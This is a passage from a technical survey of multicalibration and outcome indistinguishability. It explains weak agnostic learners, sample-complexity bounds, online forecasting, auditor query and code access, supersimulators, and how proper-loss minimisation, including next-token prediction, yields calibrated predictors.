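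A faster search has to exploit some structure in the class. The exact requirement is a *weak agnostic learner*, an algorithm that receives cases with labels between −1 and 1. If some test in the class correlates with the labels above a threshold ρ, the algorithm must return a function that correlates with them above a smaller threshold τ. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any rule in the class. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) uses a simple version in which the returned function is itself a test in the class and τ is half of ρ.

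The algorithm searches for a failed test by giving a weak agnostic learner the prediction errors y − p(i) as labels, one predicted value at a time. If a group has a large enough bias at that value, the learner returns a function that correlates with the errors. The function may lie outside the class, but updating the predictor along it still lowers the squared distance by at least τ². Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this to turn any efficient weak agnostic learner into an efficient algorithm for multicalibration.

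They also prove the converse, so any method of building a multicalibrated predictor also solves the search problem. In the simplest case, the outcomes are 1 half the time and the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated. Suppose the outcomes in some group S in the class are 1 more than half the time, and let ρ be the average of y − 1/2 over the whole population, with cases outside S counted as 0. Calibration on S means that the same average for the predictions is also ρ, so the predictions must differ from 1/2 by at least ρ on average. Consider the rule that guesses 1 whenever the prediction is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Because the predictions are calibrated overall, this rule is right with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, and using it doesn't require knowing S. For example, if S contains 20% of cases and 75% of its members have outcome 1, then ρ is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the guess is right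 at least 55% of the time.

Weak agnostic learning is harder than its name suggests, because a weak agnostic learner can be converted into a strong one. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) cites results that do this through boosting, a method for combining many weak rules into a strong one, using time and data polynomial in 1/τ. Efficient learners exist for some classes, but researchers conjecture that many natural classes have none.

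For rich enough classes, cryptography gives a reason why finding a multicalibrated predictor can be slow. A pseudorandom function is a program with a secret key whose values look random to anyone without the key, even after seeing many of them. Suppose the class contains one test for each 200-bit key, and Nature picks a key and uses that function to determine the outcomes. The function with the key built in is a small, perfect predictor. But a fast algorithm for finding any multicalibrated predictor would also give a fast way to guess the function's values without the key, contradicting the assumption that they look random. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, the time needed is at least some fixed power of the number of tests.

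With the hidden halves, the constant prediction 1/2 passed because no efficient checker could tell the halves apart. Here an efficient checker exists, and the constant 1/2 fails it badly, but nobody can find it. In other cases too, an audit that finds no failed test is evidence only about the tests its search could have found.

In practice, learners use a search that often works. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes a general version, which fits a simple model, such as a regression or a decision tree, to the current prediction errors and treats the fitted model as a candidate test. The algorithm then measures each candidate's bias on separate data, updates the predictor along the candidate with the worst bias, and stops when that bias is small enough. Before deciding whether to stop, it divides the bias by the root mean square of the test's weights, which gives small groups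 more influence. For example, an error of 0.5 on 1% of the population is a bias of only 0.005, but 0.05 after the division.

Ye and Li's simulations show why correcting an accurate model can still be worthwhile. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, often had a smaller overall error than a linear model but larger biases within groups. They also find that too many updates can overfit the data, so it helps to stop early. The guarantee that every update improves the predictor holds for exact biases, and a learner has only estimates. (Ordinary loss minimisation can sometimes give a multicalibrated predictor without any explicit search.)

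### How much data a learner needs

A modest sample is enough to estimate many biases at once if the predictor and the tests are fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 15,000 independent records are enough to estimate a million biases to within 0.05, with at most a 1% chance that any estimate is further off. A billion biases need only about 21,000 records, because the required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of tests.

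Reusing the same records in every round causes a problem, because after an update the predictor depends on those records, and so do the slices that the next round examines. Fresh records for every round would avoid this, but 100 rounds would then need 1.5 million records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse the records with methods from differential privacy, which add noise so that no answer depends much on any one record. These answers remain accurate for the wider population even when later questions depend on earlier answers. For groups that make up a tenth of the population, this replaces a factor of a million in their bound on the number of records needed with a factor of about 32.

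The best possible rate for the ordinary multicalibration error, as opposed to the swap error, was unknown until *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) showed that about ε⁻³ records are necessary and sufficient to reach an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result assumes independent records from one unknown distribution and a finite collection of groups whose number may grow as any fixed power of 1/ε. Plain calibration needs about ε⁻² records, as does multicalibration with a fixed number of groups. The original 2017 algorithm needs about ε⁻⁷ under the same measure of error.

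Building the predictor takes even more samples if it has to give several related properties of an outcome, such as the mean, variance and skewness of the length of a hospital stay. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show that k such properties require about ε to the power −(k + 2) samples, when k is at least 2 and some regularity conditions hold.

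| Task | Records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration, or a fixed number of groups | ε⁻² | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | ε⁻³ | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Mean, variance and skewness together | ε⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 3.2 million | 10 billion |
| Multicalibration, 2017 algorithm | ε⁻⁷ | 10 million | 1.3 billion | 100 trillion |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing rows but not for planning a study. A hospital with 10,000 records could hope for a multicalibration error of about 0.05, and halving it would take about eight times as many records. The lower bound is for the worst case, and many real problems may be easier.

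The hard example behind the lower bound has about 1/ε types of case, each with its own true rate. A small collection of groups forces the predictor to be close to the true rate on average over the types. Estimating one rate to within ε takes about ε⁻² records, so estimating all of them takes about ε⁻³. Plain calibration doesn't require these estimates, because a predictor that assigns everyone the overall average is already calibrated.

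The number of records needed for multicalibration grows slowly with the number of groups. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives the rate as log|G|/ε² + 1/ε³, where |G| is the number of groups and ε is the allowed error, provided that there are not too few groups. The sum of the sizes of a group's errors over m predicted values equals the largest total over all ways of giving those errors plus or minus signs. Checking every group therefore takes |G| · 2^m tests, and the logarithm of that number is log|G| plus a multiple of m. A predictor needs about 1/ε values to be accurate to ε, so replacing m with 1/ε and dividing by ε² gives both terms. For a million groups and ε = 0.05, the terms are about 5,500 and 8,000. The paper also shows that multiaccuracy combined with overall calibration can need fewer records than multicalibration, although a predictor that makes no random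 choices needs more for this than one that does.

Many of the efficient algorithms produce a predictor that picks its answer partly by chance, so the same patient could get different scores at different times. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that predictors that always give the same answer for the same case can also reach the ε⁻³ rate for full multicalibration. The best earlier method for such predictors needed about ε⁻⁶.

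Algorithms that reach these rates by going through every group are impractical for very large classes. Okoroafor studies learners that can access the class only by calling a routine that returns the best test for any weighting of the cases. About d/ε³ records are enough for these learners, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. Going through the class (or a finite approximation to it) takes only about ε⁻³ + d/ε² records. With d = 400 and ε = 0.05, the two figures are 3.2 million and 168,000. Okoroafor proves that learners making a reasonable number of calls can't avoid needing the extra records when d lies between about 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε. For some classes, training a multicalibrated predictor with such a routine is easier than estimating the ordinary error of someone else's predictor.

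### When cases arrive one at a time

A weather forecaster has to predict each day's weather before seeing it, and may not be able to assume that the days are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In the *online* version of the problem, an adversary may choose the cases and outcomes. The error after T rounds is the ordinary multicalibration error with totals in place of averages. The best known algorithms keep it to about T^(2/3) times the square root of log|G|, so the average error per round shrinks as T^(−1/3). Ignoring constant factors, the average error is 0.1 after 1,000 rounds (less than three years of daily forecasts) and 0.01 after a million (more than 2,700 years).

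*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains the rate by imagining a forecaster who knows each day's true probability and rounds it to a grid. Take a million days and a grid of 100 values. Rounding shifts each prediction by at most 0.005, which adds up to at most 5,000 over all the days. If the forecaster uses each value 10,000 times, chance makes the number of wet days differ from its expected value by at most about 50 on average, which adds up to another 5,000 over all the values. The total is 10,000, which is T^(2/3), where T is the number of days. A finer grid would reduce the rounding error but increase the error from chance. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities can get the same guarantee with some randomised strategy.

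For plain calibration, a forecaster can do slightly better than honest rounding by misreporting on purpose, so that new errors cancel old ones. The lowest possible total error is still unknown, but it lies between about T^0.544 and a power of T just below 2/3.

Multicalibration can remove this advantage. In the paper's lower bound, the description of each case reveals its true probability, and three groups are enough: predictions that are clearly too high, clearly too low, and about right. A forecaster who often misreports builds up a large error in one of the first two groups, while one who rarely does builds up random error in the third. Either way, the total error is at least of order T^(2/3).

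These three groups depend on the prediction as well as the case. If the groups depend only on the case and their number is fixed, a forecaster can run a separate plain calibration algorithm for each combination of groups. Multicalibration is then at most a constant factor harder than plain calibration. With about (log T)³ groups of this kind, the T^(2/3) lower bound holds again, up to logarithmic factors.

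When average error falls as T^(−1/3), reaching error ε takes ε⁻³ rounds, which is also the number of independent records a learner needs. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* obtains its upper bound by running an online algorithm once through the records and averaging the prediction rules it used. Independent records make plain calibration strictly easier than it is against an adversary, but they do not improve the exponent for multicalibration with a growing number of groups.

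## What changes when checkers may query the predictor or read its code?

The checkers described so far see at most the prediction for the case they are judging. A real auditor might ask for more, and Dwork and colleagues define two further levels of access. In *oracle-access OI*, their medical board can also run the survival program on any other patient, real or invented. It could take the file of a 60-year-old smoker, change the age or smoking status, and see how the estimate changes. In *code-access OI*, the board can read the program's code.

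The board still has to tell real outcomes from artificial ones. Finding that the estimates are erratic doesn't help by itself, because the program gives the same estimates whether the outcomes are real or artificial. A query helps only if the answer is evidence about whether this patient's outcome is real.

The timing of the board's queries also matters, because queries add power only when the checker can choose them after seeing the case. Suppose the board can experiment with the program for a week, with unlimited computing power, but must then return it and keep only a page of notes. Afterwards it judges each patient from the file, the outcome, the estimate and its notes. Dwork and colleagues call this *lunchtime* access, after a cryptographic attack in which someone can use a device only while its owner is away. They prove that it adds nothing to sample access. For any particular program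 the notes are a fixed string, and a checker with that string built in is an ordinary sample-access checker of the same size. A predictor that passes all sample-access checkers of that size therefore passes this one too.

### Building a predictor that its own checkers consult

When checkers may query the predictor, Dwork and colleagues let them query its current version at each step of the update procedure. Otherwise the construction would seem circular, because the procedure builds the predictor out of checkers that would need to query the finished predictor. If no checker has an advantage above ε when it queries the current version, that version satisfies the definition and the procedure stops. If some checker D does have such an advantage, then with the current version held fixed, D(i, 1) − D(i, 0) is an ordinary weight for each case i, and the usual update along it brings the predictions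 closer to p*.

The updated predictor answers queries differently, so a checker that had no advantage before may now gain one. But the limit on the number of updates is the same as without queries, because the squared distance to p* does not depend on the checkers. For ε = 0.1 and a predictor that starts at 1/2 everywhere, the limit is 25 updates.

The number of updates stays small, but the predictor does not. To answer a query about another case, a checker needs a full copy of the current version. Each update runs the checker twice, once for each possible outcome. If the checker makes q queries, the new version therefore contains 2q copies of the old one inside the checkers, and one more to supply the prediction that the update corrects. If the checker has size s and the predictor has size s_t after t updates, then

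s_(t+1) ≤ 3s + (2q + 1) · s_t,

where one of the three s terms covers the arithmetic. With ten queries, the size can grow 21-fold at each update, or by a factor of about 10^33 over 25 updates. Under sample access, the same 25 updates require only 50 copies of a checker, because the current version has already computed the one prediction that the checkers need.

Giving checkers access to the code can require an even larger predictor, depending on how fast a checker's size may grow with the length of the code. A checker must grow at least in proportion to that length to read all of the code. If its size grows only as the square root of the length, a predictor of size about s/ε⁴ is enough. If it grows slightly faster than the length, the checker can run the code to answer its own queries, and the bound is similar to the one for queries. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, each update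 may raise the predictor's size to a power instead of multiplying it. If each update only squared the size, 25 updates would raise the original size to the power 2^25 (about 34 million).

| What the checker can use | Predictor size that is always enough |
|---|---|
| At most the prediction for the sampled case | O(s/ε²) |
| Predictions for q cases of its choice | s · q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| The code, with size polynomial in the code's length | s^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

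None of these bounds depends on how complex Nature is.

### How a cheap checker can demand expensive answers

These sizes are upper bounds, so they don't rule out a much better construction. When checkers may query the predictor, Dwork and colleagues give strong evidence that no construction can avoid an exponent that grows with 1/ε. They describe a Nature for which queries let a checker with little compute verify answers that it could not work out alone.

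In one example, the cases fall into m levels, each with an equal share of the population. Every case is a yes-or-no question, and its outcome is the correct answer. The questions in level 1 are easy. Each later level is harder, but anyone who could look up answers from the level below could answer its questions quickly. Each level has its own checker, which outputs no on cases from any other level. Given a case from its own level, the checker works out the correct answer by querying the predictor about the level below, and outputs yes if the outcome matches.

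The checker for level 1 works without the predictor's answers, so a predictor that passes it must be right about nearly all of level 1. Those answers then make the checker for level 2 reliable. That checker accepts nearly all real outcomes from its level, so the predictor must also be right about nearly all of level 2 to pass. Repeating the argument shows that the predictor must be right about level m, although the checker for level m does little more work than the one for level 2.

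Counting cliques is a problem with this structure. In a network, a *k-clique* is a set of k points that are all linked to each other. The number of k-cliques containing a given point equals the number of (k − 1)-cliques among its neighbours. Adding these numbers over all points counts each k-clique k times, so dividing the sum by k gives the number of k-cliques. For example, if five people all know each other, each person's four acquaintances form four cliques of three. The sum is 20, and dividing by 4 gives the five cliques of four. A checker can therefore count the k-cliques in a network of n points with n queries about (k − 1)-cliques.

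The full argument has to allow for imperfect predictors. Each level contains only 1/m of the cases, so a permitted advantage of 1/(100m) amounts to about 1% within a level. The predictor can therefore be wrong about a few per cent of the cases on each level, and these might be the ones that the next checker queries. A method by Goldreich and Rothblum solves this problem by recovering the answer to any question about cliques from the answers to a few random questions, which are probably right. Repeating the method makes errors rarer. Since the outcomes also have to be 0 or 1, each outcome indicates whether the sum of a random selection of the count's binary digits is odd.

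A predictor that passes all these checkers can therefore be used to count large cliques. Each checker takes about n³ steps, but the known algorithms for counting k-cliques take n to a power proportional to k. The lower bound assumes that no randomised algorithm does fundamentally better. This follows from a standard conjecture, a version of the exponential time hypothesis, about how long it takes to count the solutions of a logical formula. If the power is k/2, for example, then with 1,000 points and cliques of 30, each checker takes about a billion steps, while the predictor needs about 10^45. The permitted advantage in this example is 1/3,000. In general, the power of n in the predictor's running time must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, whereas in the construction above it grows in proportion to 1/ε².

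Dwork and colleagues also prove a version with a milder assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. BPP is the class that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time. If the two classes differ, there is a Nature and a collection of polynomial-time checkers that no polynomial-time predictor can pass. This conclusion is stronger than the one from cliques, where the predictor's running time is still polynomial for any fixed k. But the permitted advantage now has to shrink as the cases get longer, and Nature's outcomes take exponential time to compute, compared with polynomial time for a fixed k in the clique example.

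### What the lower bound means for auditors

In these examples, weak checkers with query access can force a predictor to be close to p*. They could not do this with only sample access, because a predictor of size O(s/ε²) would pass their checks even though, by assumption, it is too small to count the larger cliques.

Dwork and colleagues argue from this that anyone auditing an algorithmic risk score should at least be able to query the program, because an auditor with a fixed computing budget can then run much stronger tests than one who sees only past predictions. Courts in the United States often use such scores, and people who want to audit them disagree about what an auditor should see. Given the lunchtime result, the auditor should also have query access while examining the cases, because a demonstration beforehand is much less useful.

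How much this result supports a particular audit depends on what the program predicts. Queries are powerful in the lower bound because hard questions break down into easier ones that the predictor must also make predictions for. There is no obvious reason to expect questions about reoffending or cancer survival to break down this way. Queries might still be useful there, but the theorem does not prove it.

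The same result is also a reason for caution about legally requiring predictors to pass such an audit. Under sample access, some predictor not much larger than the checkers always passes, so a failed audit means that a better predictor of modest size exists, even if it is hard to find. With queries, a developer may fail because any predictor that passes would need an impractical amount of computation. The failure still reveals a real fault, since the checker has used the predictor's own answers to find a quick way to improve its predictions. But correcting the fault produces a new predictor, whose answers may allow further improvements. In the clique example, this process ends only when the predictor can count the largest cliques. Dwork and colleagues find this potentially disturbing. In earlier work on indistinguishability, an imitation that a class of checkers could not distinguish from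 the original usually needed only polynomially more computation than the checkers, however complex the original was.

Full access to the code also doesn't guarantee that a predictor that passes is close to the truth. In the example of the hidden halves, the predictor is a one-line program that returns 1/2. An efficient checker learns nothing from that line about which half a patient belongs to, so the program passes at all four levels even though its prediction is off by 1/2 for every patient.

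### Predictors that fool checkers larger than themselves

Queries let a small checker use computation that it is too small to do itself. They add nothing to a checker large enough to contain the predictor, since we can build copies of the predictor into it. We can also build in the code, which is a fixed string for any particular predictor. So a predictor that passes every checker of a sufficiently larger size also passes smaller checkers that query it or read its code.

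Dwork and Tankala call a predictor that passes checkers larger than itself a *supersimulator*. They point out that the code-access construction already implied that such predictors exist, because a checker that reads the whole code must be larger than the code. Earlier work had not observed that the result is interesting even when nobody reads the code. They also note that a supersimulator is close to multicalibrated once its predictions are rounded, provided the checkers are large enough to compute a prediction and then test it.

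The known bounds on the size of a supersimulator are enormous. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) gives an example in which each case is a string of n bits, the permitted advantage ε is 0.1, and a predictor of size s has to pass all checkers of size up to s^100. For every Nature with yes-or-no outcomes, some s between n and n^(10^300) works. The short proof in their 2025 paper suggests a lower maximum exponent of about 100^33, or 10^66, because it needs at most 1/(3ε²) ≈ 33 updates and each can raise the size to roughly the hundredth power. A predictor of either maximum size would be far too large for any computer. It is "polynomial" only in the sense that the bound on the exponent does not depend on n or on Nature.

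An older counterexample by Trevisan and colleagues does not rule out supersimulators, because it chooses Nature after the predictor's size, whereas Dwork and Tankala fix Nature first. For any predictor size, the counterexample gives a Nature that is too complex for predictors of that size by a factor of only about n, and none of them correlates with it by more than 1/10. A checker slightly larger than the predictors can compute this Nature's outcomes and so tell every such predictor apart from Nature. But once this Nature is fixed, Dwork and Tankala can choose a larger predictor that computes its outcomes exactly.

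The lower bounds for query access do not rule out supersimulators either, even though a supersimulator also passes checkers that make queries. The upper bound on a supersimulator's size is far above the size that the clique-counting bound requires, so a supersimulator can be large enough to count the cliques. The argument from BPP ≠ PSPACE applies only when the permitted advantage shrinks as the cases get longer. The exponent in the supersimulator's size then grows, so the size is no longer polynomial.

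Despite their size, supersimulators are useful in proofs. Dwork and Tankala use them to show which properties of an unknown yes-or-no function a small circuit can test from a few labelled examples. These are essentially the properties that depend only on the function's average over each part of a partition of the inputs, where a small circuit can compute which part an input belongs to. The proof replaces the original test with a simpler imitation, which checkers slightly larger than the imitation must be unable to distinguish from the original.

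The 2025 paper also notes that the argument for supersimulators resembles one that Błasiok and colleagues use for neural networks of different sizes.

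## Which training objectives produce such a predictor?

The audit-and-update procedure builds a multicalibrated predictor by finding failed tests and correcting them one at a time. Most developers of machine-learning models instead choose a single number to minimise, usually a proper loss such as cross-entropy, and adjust the model until the number stops falling. A predictor can also be trained against a checker that is trained at the same time. These approaches are closely related, because a failed test always shows a way to lower the loss.

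### A game between predictor and checker

*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) describes multicalibration as a game. One player picks a predictor. The other picks a test and a direction, too high or too low, and scores the predictor's bias on that test in that direction. If the first player knew p* and picked it, the second player would score zero. No predictor can guarantee a lower score, because the second player can always switch direction. A predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance ε exactly when the second player can score at most ε against it.

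The game can be played over many rounds. In each round, a player can make the best reply to the opponent's move, or follow a *no-regret* algorithm, which changes its choice gradually and does nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the known multicalibration algorithms differ only in which player uses which method. In audit-and-update, the checker replies with a test that the predictor fails badly, and the predictor changes gradually. In online forecasting, the forecaster makes the best reply each day to a gradually changing mixture of tests. This view also led to faster algorithms. For outcomes with m possible values, they reduce the number of searches for a failed test from order m/ε² to order ln(m)/ε², which is about 145 times fewer for 1,000 values, ignoring constants.

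In a *generative adversarial network*, both players are neural networks. A generator produces samples, a checker learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns from the checker's verdicts. This method was very successful for images but much less so for text. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, argue that for text the game is a roundabout way of minimising an ordinary loss. Their simplest example is a *log-linear* model, which gives a text x a probability proportional to

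exp(θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + ... ).

Each feature f_j(x) is a number between 0 and 1, such as the scaled count of a particular word, and each θ_j is an adjustable weight. We can also treat each feature as a checker. When θ_j increases slightly, the average cross-entropy loss changes at the rate

(average of f_j on generated text) − (average of f_j on real text),

which is the checker's advantage, with a sign. If the word "the" is rarer in generated text than in real text, this rate is negative, so raising the word's weight lowers the loss. At the minimum all the rates are zero, and the model passes every checker on the list although nobody has trained a checker.

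Minimising cross-entropy and minimising distinguishability can favour different models when the model class is too simple. Suppose we model the ages of everyone alive as equally likely whole numbers from 0 to m. Minimising cross-entropy gives m = 119, the age of the oldest person when Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wrote, because any smaller m would give that age probability zero and make the loss infinite. But a sixth of the model's samples are then aged 100 or more, which any checker could detect. A smaller m would make the samples harder to distinguish from the real population.

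Adversarial training is still useful when there are examples of good answers but no automatic way to score new ones. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a language model to reason against a critic that tries to tell its answers from experts' answers. However, the model only has to fool the current critic. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a critic updated only once per model update can fall behind, which makes its verdicts noisy and easy to exploit. Its remedies include updating the critic more often and limiting the size of its rewards. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) mixes older samples into the critic's training data, because a critic may lose the ability to detect old faults once they disappear. A model that passes such a critic could still fail another checker of the same size.

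### Minimising a proper loss

Błasiok and colleagues prove that plain loss minimisation, which involves no checker, usually gives multicalibration when the predictor is a large enough neural network. Let the tests be all those that a network with k nodes can compute, and let α be any positive number. Then for all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, a network with n nodes passes every test with tolerance √(α + ε) if its average squared error is within ε of the lowest possible for its size.

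The proof uses the same update as the audit procedure, although nobody has to carry it out. Suppose a predictor p with n nodes has bias b on some test c. Adding b · c to its predictions and clipping them to [0, 1] lowers the squared error by at least b². A network with n + k + 2 nodes can compute the result, using n nodes for p, k for c and two for the clipping. Write L(n) for the lowest possible loss at size n. Since p is within ε of L(n),

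b² ≤ (loss of p) − L(n + k + 2)
≤ ε + L(n) − L(n + k + 2).

If the extra k + 2 nodes lower the best possible loss by at most α, then b² ≤ α + ε, which is the claim.

To count the exceptional sizes, where the extra nodes lower the best loss by more than α, we can split the sizes into k + 2 sequences. Each sequence starts at one of 0, 1, …, k + 1 and increases in steps of k + 2. The best loss is between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so it can drop by more than α at most 1/α times along each sequence. There are therefore at most (k + 2)/α exceptional sizes.

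For tests with k = 1,000 nodes, α = 0.01 and ε close to 0, there are at most 1,002/0.01 = 100,200 exceptional sizes, and at every other size the best network has a multicalibration error of at most 0.1. The exceptional sizes could all be small ones, so we can't conclude anything about a particular network with fewer than 100,200 nodes. At most about 1% of sizes up to 10 million are exceptional. An error bound of 0.1 is also loose, especially for small groups. Reducing it to 0.01 requires α = 0.0001, which raises the limit to about 10 million exceptional sizes.

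The theorem allows the best network of a given size to be far from p*, as long as slightly larger networks don't achieve much lower loss. If the network were large enough to represent p*, minimising the loss would find p*, and multicalibration would follow trivially.

A penalty on size removes the exceptions. Suppose the developer chooses both the network and its number of nodes to minimise the loss plus a penalty of α/(k + 2) per node. Adding k + 2 nodes then raises the penalty by exactly α. If those nodes could lower the loss by more than α + ε, the chosen network would not be within ε of the minimum. So every test has b² ≤ α + ε, whatever size the developer chooses. The best choice has at most (k + 2)/α nodes, because the penalty on a larger network would exceed 1, the greatest possible loss. In the example, the penalty is about 0.00001 per node and the network has at most 100,200 nodes.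 Błasiok and colleagues point out that the cost of running a larger model can act as a penalty of this kind.

The argument works for any family of predictors that can include such corrections with a small increase in size, and it extends to cross-entropy and other proper losses. For some families, the limit on the number of exceptional sizes can't be lowered much. Suppose each case is a record of 101 fair coin tosses, the outcome is 1 if most of them are heads, and a predictor's size is the number of tosses it reads. A predictor that reads 100 or fewer misses at least one toss. That toss is slightly correlated with the outcome, so a test that reads only that toss detects a bias of about 0.04. Every size from 0 to 100 therefore fails, however well the predictor uses the tosses it reads. It is unknown whether neural networks can fail at this many sizes.

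Smaller models can also achieve multicalibration under extra assumptions. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses standard software to minimise a loss over sums of decision trees of depth at most two. It proves multicalibration under a condition on the data called loss saturation, which held in all of its experiments.

### When no simple correction lowers the loss

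A model that can't absorb corrections can be miscalibrated even if it minimises a proper loss, as logistic regression shows. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of a case's features and turns it into a probability with a fixed S-shaped curve. The user guide for scikit-learn, a programming library, has described its predictions as well calibrated by default because it minimises a proper loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single feature x. In the half of cases with outcome 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in the half with outcome 1, it is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true rate of outcome 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 1/2 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

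An S-shaped curve can't stay flat in the middle, so the one with the lowest cross-entropy rises from about 0.19 at x = −1 to about 0.81 at x = 1. Half of all cases lie in this stretch, and all of them have a true rate of 1/2, so only half of the cases predicted at 0.8 have outcome 1. Logistic regression can also produce a constant prediction of 1/2, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher cross-entropy.

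Logistic regression satisfies a form of multiaccuracy. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is zero, so the average of each feature times the prediction error is also zero. A test that weights the errors by one of the model's own features therefore finds no bias. The failure appears only when the test can also use the prediction.

Błasiok and colleagues identify the missing condition, a kind of local optimality. A *post-processing* replaces each prediction v with another number, using only v. If the cases predicted at v have outcome 1 at a different rate u, replacing v with u lowers the squared error. A predictor is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing lowers its squared error. That error may still be far higher than a better predictor could achieve.

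For approximate calibration, they consider only gentle corrections, meaning that the amount added to a prediction changes no faster than the prediction does. Let G be the largest reduction in average squared error from such a correction, and let S be the smooth calibration error. They prove that

S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

To see why, let η(v) be the amount added to a prediction v. The correction reduces the squared error by

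2E[η(p(i)) · (y − p(i))] − E[η(p(i))²].

For the upper bound, the first term is at most 2S because η is one of the tests that define the smooth calibration error, and the second term only lowers the total. For the lower bound, if any of these tests has bias b, using b times the test as the correction lowers the loss by at least b², as in the audit procedure.

In the earlier example, where the prediction was 0.499 when the outcome was always 0 and 0.501 when it was always 1, the best gentle correction reduces the squared error by only about 0.001, twice the smooth calibration error. An abrupt correction to 0 and 1 would reduce the squared error from 0.249 to 0, but the definition excludes such corrections.

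For cross-entropy, the correction has to apply to the *logit*, ln(v/(1 − v)), which a network usually computes just before converting it into a probability. Otherwise, a small calibration error doesn't guarantee that a correction could reduce the loss only slightly. For example, if the true rates are 0.1 and 0.9 and the predictions approach 0 and 1, the smooth calibration error approaches only 0.05, but the reduction in cross-entropy that a correction could achieve grows without limit.

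A neural network can make gentle corrections to its predictions with a few extra layers. If adding those layers and retraining would no longer reduce the loss on new data, the network must already be nearly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why many recent networks are well calibrated. Some older image classifiers were not, probably because developers trained them to fit small data sets almost perfectly, so a low loss on the training data no longer meant a low loss on new data. A similar argument applies to multicalibration if the corrections can depend on the case as well as the prediction.

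### Predicting text one token at a time

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy on the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A model can be good at this and still write text that is easy to recognise as artificial. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two can produce plausible three-word sequences, but a checker that examines sequences of four or more words will soon detect the bad grammar.

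*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that minimising the next-token loss protects even against checkers that read longer passages. A *k-token checker* receives the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which come from either the document or the model. Its advantage a is the difference between how often it outputs yes on generated continuations and on real ones, averaged over all starting points in the document.

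As before, the proof turns a successful checker into a better model. If the checker outputs yes more often on generated text, the correction multiplies the probability of every k-token continuation that gets a yes by e^(−a), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It can't do this at every position, because neighbouring passages overlap. Cao and Vempala therefore divide the passages into k sets by starting position, so that passages in the same set don't overlap. They correct only the set on which the checker does best, which has about n/k passages in a document of n tokens.

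The *KL divergence* measures the improvement. It is the average, over real documents, of the logarithm of the ratio of a document's true probability to the probability the model gives it. On each corrected passage, lowering the probability of suspicious continuations reduces the divergence by about a², and the rescaling adds back at most about a²/2. Over all n/k passages, the exact guarantee is a total reduction of at least a²n/(4k). Since the KL divergence equals n times the next-token loss minus a constant, the loss per token falls by at least a²/(4k), however long the document is.

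This gives a stopping rule that doesn't require finding any checker:

1. Choose a model size and find the model of that size with the lowest next-token loss.
2. Do the same for the next size on a list, which leaves enough room for one correction.
3. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k), keep the smaller model. Otherwise, move up one size and repeat.

If the smaller model failed a checker with an advantage above ε, correcting it would give a model within the larger size with a loss more than ε²/(4k) lower. So when the rule stops, no checker has an advantage above ε against the smaller model. The loss can fall by that much only a limited number of times, because a model that gives all V possible tokens equal probability has a loss of only ln V. With 50,000 tokens, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 43,000. Cao and Vempala pick the starting size at random from a list ten times as long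 as this limit, so with probability at least 0.9 they need to train only two models.

The theorem applies to *recurrent* networks, which read a text one token at a time and store information in memory nodes. For each correction, Cao and Vempala copy only the memory nodes and reuse the rest of the network, since copying all of it would double its size each time. This keeps the final size to order k²(s + k)/ε⁴ for checkers of size s, which is polynomial in k and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

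The bound on running time is much worse. Even for a small fixed vocabulary, it is proportional to (k · 2^k) raised to a power of order k/ε². The rescaling step has to add up the probabilities of all possible k-token continuations, and each new correction repeats the calculations of the earlier ones. With 50,000 tokens and k = 10, there are about 10^47 continuations.

Some texts probably make a long running time unavoidable. Suppose every document consists of a large random number followed by its prime factors. A small checker can multiply the factors and confirm that they are prime, so a model can pass only if it can usually factor the number, and no fast way to do this is known on ordinary computers. In the clique-counting example, checkers could also verify answers that they could not compute, but they needed to query the predictor to do so, whereas here the generated text contains the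 answer.

### What a low loss leaves open

These theorems are about models with the lowest possible loss, or nearly the lowest, among all models of a given size. Developers use gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps and may end up with a higher loss. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent would usually find a simple correction if one were available. They also warn against concluding that a low loss ensures fairness, because a network can't protect a group that nobody could identify from its inputs.

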